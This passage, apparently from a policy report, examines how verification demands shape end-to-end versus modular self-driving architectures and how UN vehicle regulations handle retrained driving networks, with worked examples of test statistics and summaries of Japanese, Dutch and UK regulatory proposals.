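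Waymo makes two arguments against purely end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that they could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo also objects that it is hard to understand how such systems make decisions. Only the second argument concerns verification, because it is about evidence rather than how safely the systems drive. Waymo links it to public trust and its own safety process, not to a regulation.

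Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, opposes most hybrids but accepts that the need for evidence affects design. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says Wayve can't just add data and hope that errors go away. He says its architecture has to be functionally safe and support a "robust behavioral safety case", and that this creates architectural challenges. His statement is stronger evidence than the same statement from GM, because he has no incentive to make end-to-end systems sound hard to approve.

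He disagrees about the solution. People in the industry still ask him for end-to-end AI with hard constraints or safety guarantees, and he replies that hybrids often combine the worst of both approaches or just add cost and complexity. He also thinks it naive to expect to trace a complex machine's decision to a single line of code. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. That is a fair objection to a long list of rules about particular scenes, but it has less force against a program that only checks whether a path runs into something.

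Wayve's customers may influence what it builds more than regulators do. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but says it is "difficult to peer into it and ...", according to Claims Journal. More than a year earlier, Nissan had announced that it would combine the system with its own lidar perception, and presented the combination as a way to avoid collisions. Nissan hasn't said that it added the lidar because Wayve's network was hard to inspect.

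Verification can also give developers a reason to choose end-to-end systems. Dickmann, who worked on automated driving for two decades, recalls that with older modular systems, developers had to redo parts of the engineering and the safety case for every new region or vehicle variant. A single network trained on data from many cars and countries could reduce this repetition. But the saving depends on how much evidence an authority lets the developer reuse, and Dickmann expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems to be about explainability for European type approval.

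### What the McKinsey survey can add

The survey evidence is thin. McKinsey, a management consultancy, lists the "top three ADAS challenges" (ADAS are advanced driver-assistance systems) from its informal survey of more than 40 industry leaders, mentioned earlier. Safety assurance came first at 23%, followed by the computing power needed in the car and regulatory and legal uncertainty, at 14% each.

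In a group of 40, these shares are about nine people for safety assurance and six for each of the others. If two people had answered differently, the gap could have nearly disappeared. The leaders were also not a random sample, and a consultancy that advises companies on such challenges has some interest in drawing attention to them.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem. A respondent who names safety assurance as the top challenge may address it by running more simulations, limiting the roads on which the system works, or keeping the driver responsible, none of which requires a new architecture. The survey is also about driver assistance, which requires less proof of safety. At most, it supports the view that producing evidence is a serious burden.

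### Other explanations for the same designs

Driving performance explains much of the move towards large networks. Waymo says they make better use of its data, and Wayve says they cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Performance also explains some of the structure that Waymo kept, which an outside observer could easily mistake for a compliance feature. In training, Waymo found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. It says that its readable descriptions of objects and roads make large simulations efficient and provide clear feedback for training, as well as allowing safety checks.

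Developers' designs match their data supply quite well. In ten months of 2025, Tesla's customers drove about seven times as far with its supervised system as Waymo's cars had driven in total without a human driver by June 2026. A company with that much data has less need for structure that helps a network learn from fewer examples. GM cites this need as a reason for its hybrid design.

A hybrid is more expensive because its second set of perception software needs processing power in every car. Developing an end-to-end driver from scratch also takes expensive computing. McKinsey says that some leading companies are approaching a training capacity equivalent to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that many traditional carmakers are buying ready-made systems instead. A carmaker that buys a ready-made system may choose the supplier first and accept the architecture that comes with it.

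The cost of maps depends on the business. Waymo offers paid rides in about a dozen cities, so it can map every street it uses. Wayve supplies carmakers, whose buyers may drive anywhere. Kendall says Wayve showed a Nissan to the media in Tokyo four months after first driving there. That would be harder if Wayve had to map the city first. Waymo also uses maps to "jump-start" validation in a new place, so they are partly a verification tool.

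Liability is the hardest explanation to separate from regulation, because both pressures increase when there is no human in the driver's seat. A robotaxi company has to answer for crashes that might otherwise be a supervising driver's responsibility, so it would want to catch dangerous paths even if no authority examined its software.

Earlier investment matters too. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, well before modern deep learning, and built up sensors, maps and specialised models. Kendall founded Wayve in 2017, proposing a single end-to-end network. Each company now recommends a version of the approach it started with. But Waymo replaced many of its early models, so past investment can't have determined every design choice.

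Finally, companies have reasons to present a commercial choice as a safety choice. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo published its ten lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. If regulators and passengers come to expect lidar, detailed maps and years of driverless experience, competitors will find it harder to catch up. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the company's earlier account of its architecture as an attempt to build trust after its cars had killed pets. Wayve, which raised $1.5 billion in February 2026, benefits if carmakers believe that hybrids are outdated. These interests don't make the companies' technical arguments wrong, but Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other, even though his university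 works with Wayve.

The open-source project Autoware also says that a single driving network is hard to debug and validate. Since Autoware has less to gain from one company's success, this suggests that the verification problem is more than a sales argument. However, Autoware's planned hybrid is not in its current release.

### Would they have built something else without the demands?

There is only weak evidence that compliance determined the choice between modular and end-to-end driving. Only a few companies can be compared, and they differ in data, age, business model and market. Tesla kept its end-to-end system through the Dutch approval and uses the same approach in its American robotaxis. Waymo moved towards end-to-end training while running the largest driverless service on record.

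There is better evidence that verification demands affect what developers build around the network. GM says it wants readable outputs partly for validation and regulators. Wayve is matching its Level 3 and 4 sensor and system architecture to industry standards, and Kendall says the safety case creates design problems the company has to solve. The separate safety channels in BMW's Level 3 system also suit ISO 26262. This is moderately good evidence that verification influences such additions, although most of them also make the car safer or cheaper to develop.

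Waymo would probably keep its validation layer even without regulation, because a single bad crash could cost it far more than the layer does. GM might drop some of its readable outputs, but it would then lose their use in training. Developers would be most likely to drop the records and tests that mainly serve outside assessors, which they can add or remove without changing how the car chooses its path.

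## Should end-to-end systems and retrained networks have approval rules of their own?

Retraining is a stronger reason for new rules than end-to-end design is. A developer may replace an approved network with a retrained version several times a year, and tests of the old version are weak evidence about rare failures in the new one. This applies to any large driving network, including one inside a modular system, so a rule that covered only end-to-end systems would miss some affected cars.

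### What an approval covers after an update

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, an audited set of procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything an authority has approved.

A software identification number, or RxSWIN, links the approval to the software. The *x* stands for the regulation's number, so a driver assistance system approved under Regulation No. 171 has an R171SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a register of the exact software versions behind each RxSWIN. The RxSWIN has to change if an update leads to an extended or new approval. In slides hosted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Serafino Abate (2021) says that updates to machine-learned software will have to go through the same management system as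 other updates.

The number identifies an approved configuration, so it doesn't have to change with every small correction. A retrained driving network is relevant to the approval because it determines how the car drives. The manufacturer and the authority have to decide whether the network's behaviour has changed enough to need a fresh assessment.

Official views have favoured returning to the approval authority when AI software is updated. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software was itself subject to approval. OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, supported this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The guidance that the World Forum adopted in 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*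 (2024), is a little looser. Under it, AI updates must not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. Which updates this covers depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted, and the group that will amend Regulation 185 has put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of work.

These views assume that the company retrains, tests and freezes the network before releasing it. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems_Homologations Perspective* argues that static approval frameworks are becoming inadequate because AI brings dynamic learning to vehicles. That is persuasive for cars that keep learning after sale, since each would soon have its own version and no register could be kept up to date. With a frozen network, the authority still has a definite version to approve, but it is hard to decide how much testing each new version needs.

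### Editing a module and retraining a network

Suppose a developer finds that its approved cars react too late to e-scooters. If the fault is in a hand-written planner, engineers can change the rule and identify which tests used it. The perception software is unchanged, so earlier measurements of how quickly it detects a half-hidden child are still valid.

If the fault is in a neural detector, engineers have to retrain it. Retraining may make it slower to detect children, so they need to repeat all its tests. The planner's tests remain valid if the new detector's delays and errors stay within the limits used in those tests. The Tempe crash showed that these limits have to cover details such as how often the detector changes an object's label.

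In a single network, the weights that affect how the car responds to scooters may also affect how it responds to a child. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada asked the UN's AI working group to list "regression or catastrophic forgetting" among the risks. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability when a network learns from new examples. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but they can't rule it out. They can also freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few, which limits how much of the network changes but not how much the car's path can change.

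| Change | What may behave differently | Earlier evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in a hand-written planner | Paths in scenes where the rule runs | Perception tests, and planner tests that never ran the rule |
| Retrained detector in a modular system | Detection of any object | Planner tests, if the detector stays within the tested limits |
| Retrained last layers of an end-to-end network | The path in any scene | Tests of readable outputs decoded from the frozen layers |
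| Retrained end-to-end network | The path and all readable outputs | Tests of the brakes and of a separate checker's own code |

### How much earlier test evidence carries over?

Little of the test evidence about rare failures carries over to a retrained network unless engineers have a reason other than the tests to think its behaviour is unchanged. In the earlier van example, 30,000 simulated runs without a collision showed with 95% confidence that the car hits the child in no more than one run in 10,000. Suppose the developer retrains the network, repeats 3,000 of those runs and again sees no collision. By the same rule of three, the outcome could have changed in up to one run in 1,000. Adding the two limits gives 11 collisions in 10,000 runs. The 3,000 new runs alone give a limit of 10 in 10,000, so including the old runs does not lower the limit.

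To get back to one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 new runs. If only the planner has changed, a modular developer can do these runs with object lists, which takes much less computing.

Earlier tests are much more useful for measuring common behaviour. Engineers can run both versions through the same scenes and compare how far from the child each car stops. Suppose that distance typically varies by 1 metre from scene to scene, but the two versions typically differ by only 20 centimetres in the same scene. To detect that the new version stops 10 centimetres closer on average, with the error limits used earlier for mileage, engineers need about 25 matched scenes. With unmatched scenes, they would need about 1,240 for each version. But the average could look acceptable even if the new version doesn't stop at all in one scene.

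Regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, has to compare results scene by scene. Suppose the old network passes 9,900 of 10,000 stored scenes and the new one passes 9,930. The new network may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 50 new ones, and those 50 could include scenes where children step out from behind vans. Engineers should look at each of the 50 before release, even though the total has improved.

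Software teams have several ways to find such changes:

- They keep a library of past failures and run every new version through it.
- They replay large amounts of recorded driving through both versions, with no human labels, and pick out the moments when the paths differ most. They then run those scenes in a closed-loop simulator.
- They install the new version in customers' cars without letting it control anything and record where it disagrees with the version that is driving. This is also a kind of replay, and it needs spare computing power in the car.
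- They release the update to a small part of the fleet first and watch for hard braking and driver interventions.

Simulated results vary from run to run, so engineers first need to compare repeated runs of the old version to find out how much variation is normal.

A fixed library also becomes less informative the more often developers use it. A network that fails in one scene in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. If a developer trains ten such networks that fail in different places, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. The developer could release that one in good faith, although it is no safer than the others. An authority can guard against this by keeping some scenes secret and changing them regularly.

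### Japan's proposal for end-to-end systems

Japan's paper of 2 October 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, acknowledges that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they rely less on detailed maps. It raises concerns about limited visibility of how the systems reach decisions, poor reproducibility, and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident.

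Better records would partly solve the reproducibility problem. If investigators have the exact weights and the sensor data from the seconds before a crash, they can run the same network on the same scene and should get nearly the same path. Without the sensor data, they have to reconstruct the scene and can't be sure they have included whatever the network reacted to. A duty to keep the weights and sensor data would also help with modular systems, since their detectors are usually neural networks.

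Finding the root cause is harder. Engineers may edit a recorded scene and discover that a reflection on the van made the car keep going. They still may not know how the network came to respond that way, or which other reflections would have the same effect. If they retrain the network, they need regression tests to show that this fixed the fault and caused no new failures.

Japan proposed that the UN group identify the main issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements, and finally consider amendments. Japan then asked governments and industry for their views. According to a later summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the common views were that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems, that explainability and root cause analysis matter, and that end-to-end systems should not be a special case.

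Japan now wants to move to the second step, looking further at explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them. The result could be an amendment to Regulation 185 or only a revision of its guidance. The group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, has end-to-end systems on its agenda. An explainability requirement would need careful wording, because a written explanation can match a manoeuvre without having caused it. Asking for experiments that edit the scene or the explanation would be more useful than asking for an explanation alone.

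### The Dutch proposal to audit the developer

Later in October, the Netherlands put a different idea to the UN's AI working group. Manufacturers would need an AI management system, a set of audited procedures alongside those they already have for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring on the road. It would be technology-neutral and fit existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems in any industry. Its supporters could avoid both product-specific AI tests and re-approval of model updates.

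For the e-scooter update, auditors would check beforehand that the company has sound procedures for collecting new examples, repeating its tests for hidden children, deciding whether the results are good enough and withdrawing a bad version. The company could then release the retrained network under those procedures. Drivers would get the safety improvement sooner, which matters when the current version has a known fault, and authorities wouldn't have to review every version of networks whose workings they can't read anyway.

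An audit checks how the company works, but a careful company can still train a network with a rare and dangerous fault. Dropping re-approval would also depart from the position that the working party took in 2022. A compromise would be for the authority to approve the release tests in advance, including some secret scenes and a limit on new failures. The developer could then release any version that passed, but would have to return to the authority if a version failed or added a new function. If the limit covered rare collisions, however, the arithmetic above would still apply, and each version would need a great many test runs.

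In an October 2026 paper, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency consider approving an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier that sells one network to several carmakers could then have it audited once. The paper warns that the requirements would be hard to divide, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests a flexible split in which validation still takes place in the vehicle. Validation there seems necessary for an end-to-end network, because cameras mounted higher or further apart give it different images.

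### Why the UN set up a working group on AI

In November 2024 the UK told the World Forum that several UN regulations, including those on brakes, steering and driver assistance, require a functional safety assessment but come with no UN framework for assessing AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) reproduces the debate. The Netherlands said the audits under the cybersecurity and software-update regulations were useful precedents. The United States thought a full regulatory framework was premature because the technology was still developing.

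The UK and Germany formally proposed the group in March 2025. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they argued that manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and their testing bodies "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how developers had built these systems. They also argued that general AI laws might not suit vehicles. The World Forum agreed to create the group, this time with American support, but the EU insisted that the group's work should not rule out binding requirements later.

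The group has produced a list of uses, a set of definitions, a literature review and draft guiding questions. Its main product, a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems, was unfinished as of 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) requested another year, and the group now plans to submit the document to the World Forum in June 2027.

The drafts cover the right subjects. An April 2026 catalogue on GlobalAutoRegs lists 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and distribution shift (a difference between the training data and what the car encounters on the road). The UK proposed adding poor control of changes to AI software. A draft from the same month says existing rules may need to be evaluated to deal with the testing and updating of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*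 adds risks that apply throughout a system's life, such as inadequate documentation and gradual departures from procedure.

Members disagree about how prescriptive the document should be. In June 2026 Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for data sets, test criteria and pass thresholds. The American carmakers' association, AAPC, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation, and the United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's remit. In January, Canada had urged experts not to treat regulation as mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Under the German and Japanese proposal, an authority could compare a developer's tests with recommended criteria, whereas the American approach would give it a list of risks to ask about.

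Regulation 185 could take effect about five months before the reference document is due, so the first authorities to use it may have to assess driving networks without the help that the UK asked for in 2024. Changes to the regulation will take longer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for it expects at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The drafts then face a vote and a period for objections, which for Regulation 185 itself add up to at least seven months. Unless the group finishes early, new requirements are unlikely to take effect before the second half of 2028.

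### The case for technology-neutral rules

Some governments and manufacturers have opposed AI-specific rules since the UN discussions began. At an early session, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, Russia argued that AI is software and therefore a design feature, and that regulators should not write design requirements for it. Russia also said that nobody can verify the performance of AI systems, and that audits could deal with the risks. But if performance can't be verified, the authority has more reason to examine the design.

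According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA later told the working party that existing regulations still worked for the ways carmakers were using AI, and Canada said it preferred technology-neutral requirements. In 2024 OICA said that a UN group on AI should turn general AI laws into harmonised provisions for vehicles without adding new requirements. On 19 December 2025 OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, submitted a paper on the draft global rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper as a "clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". Six months later the two associations asked the AI group to reduce its table of risk-management practices to references to standards.

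Manufacturers have an obvious interest in fewer requirements, but technology-neutral rules also have practical advantages. A rule about how quickly a car must react when a hidden child comes into view applies even to designs that nobody has invented yet, and it lets an authority compare different cars on the same terms. The group that will amend Regulation 185 has terms of reference that require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. It decides by consensus, so a requirement written only for end-to-end systems would be hard to adopt.

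The main risk of neutral rules is that an authority approves an opaque system without learning how it would behave outside the tests. Two cars could pass the same 100 tests with pedestrians hidden behind parked vans. One developer can show that its planner slows beside any parked vehicle more than 2 metres high, while the other can show only that its network slowed in those 100 tests. The first has given the authority more evidence about how its car would behave near a van that wasn't tested, but a regulation that counts only passes would treat the two cars alike. Regulation 185 reduces this risk by requiring a safety case, provided the assessor has the expertise to notice the difference in evidence.

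Rules for a particular architecture would make the authority examine it, but they could also tie developers to an inspection method that is outdated or reveals little. For example, a regulation might require every end-to-end system to output labelled boxes. Developers would then have to keep the boxes even if researchers found a better way to inspect a network, and even if the boxes had little effect on the vehicle's path. Amending the rule could take years.

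Developers could also avoid a separate rule for end-to-end systems by describing their systems differently. Japan's paper describes an end-to-end system as a single AI model that performs the entire driving task. A company could divide its network into two files, train them together as before, and say that it has two models. It could also add a short program that smooths the path and argue that the network no longer performs the whole task. A wider definition based on joint training would cover both cases, but it would also include Waymo's and GM's systems, which have readable outputs and separate checks. The wider definition would still leave out a modular car with an equally opaque detector.

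A better approach is to base the duty on the evidence that a developer can produce. For every update, the regulation could require the manufacturer to show which behaviours may have changed and to repeat the tests for all of them. A developer who edited one planning rule would have few tests to repeat, while one who retrained a whole network would usually have to repeat them all, whatever it called the design. The wording would be neutral, but testing would cost end-to-end developers more. They could reduce that cost by finding reliable ways to limit what retraining changes. After a serious crash, the regulation could similarly require the manufacturer to identify the conditions that caused the failure and show that its remedy works in them.

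Authorities would still need to know what to ask about a particular kind of network. Guidance is a good place for those questions, because it can discuss end-to-end systems by name without creating a legal category that developers have a reason to avoid. Japan's second step leaves this option open.
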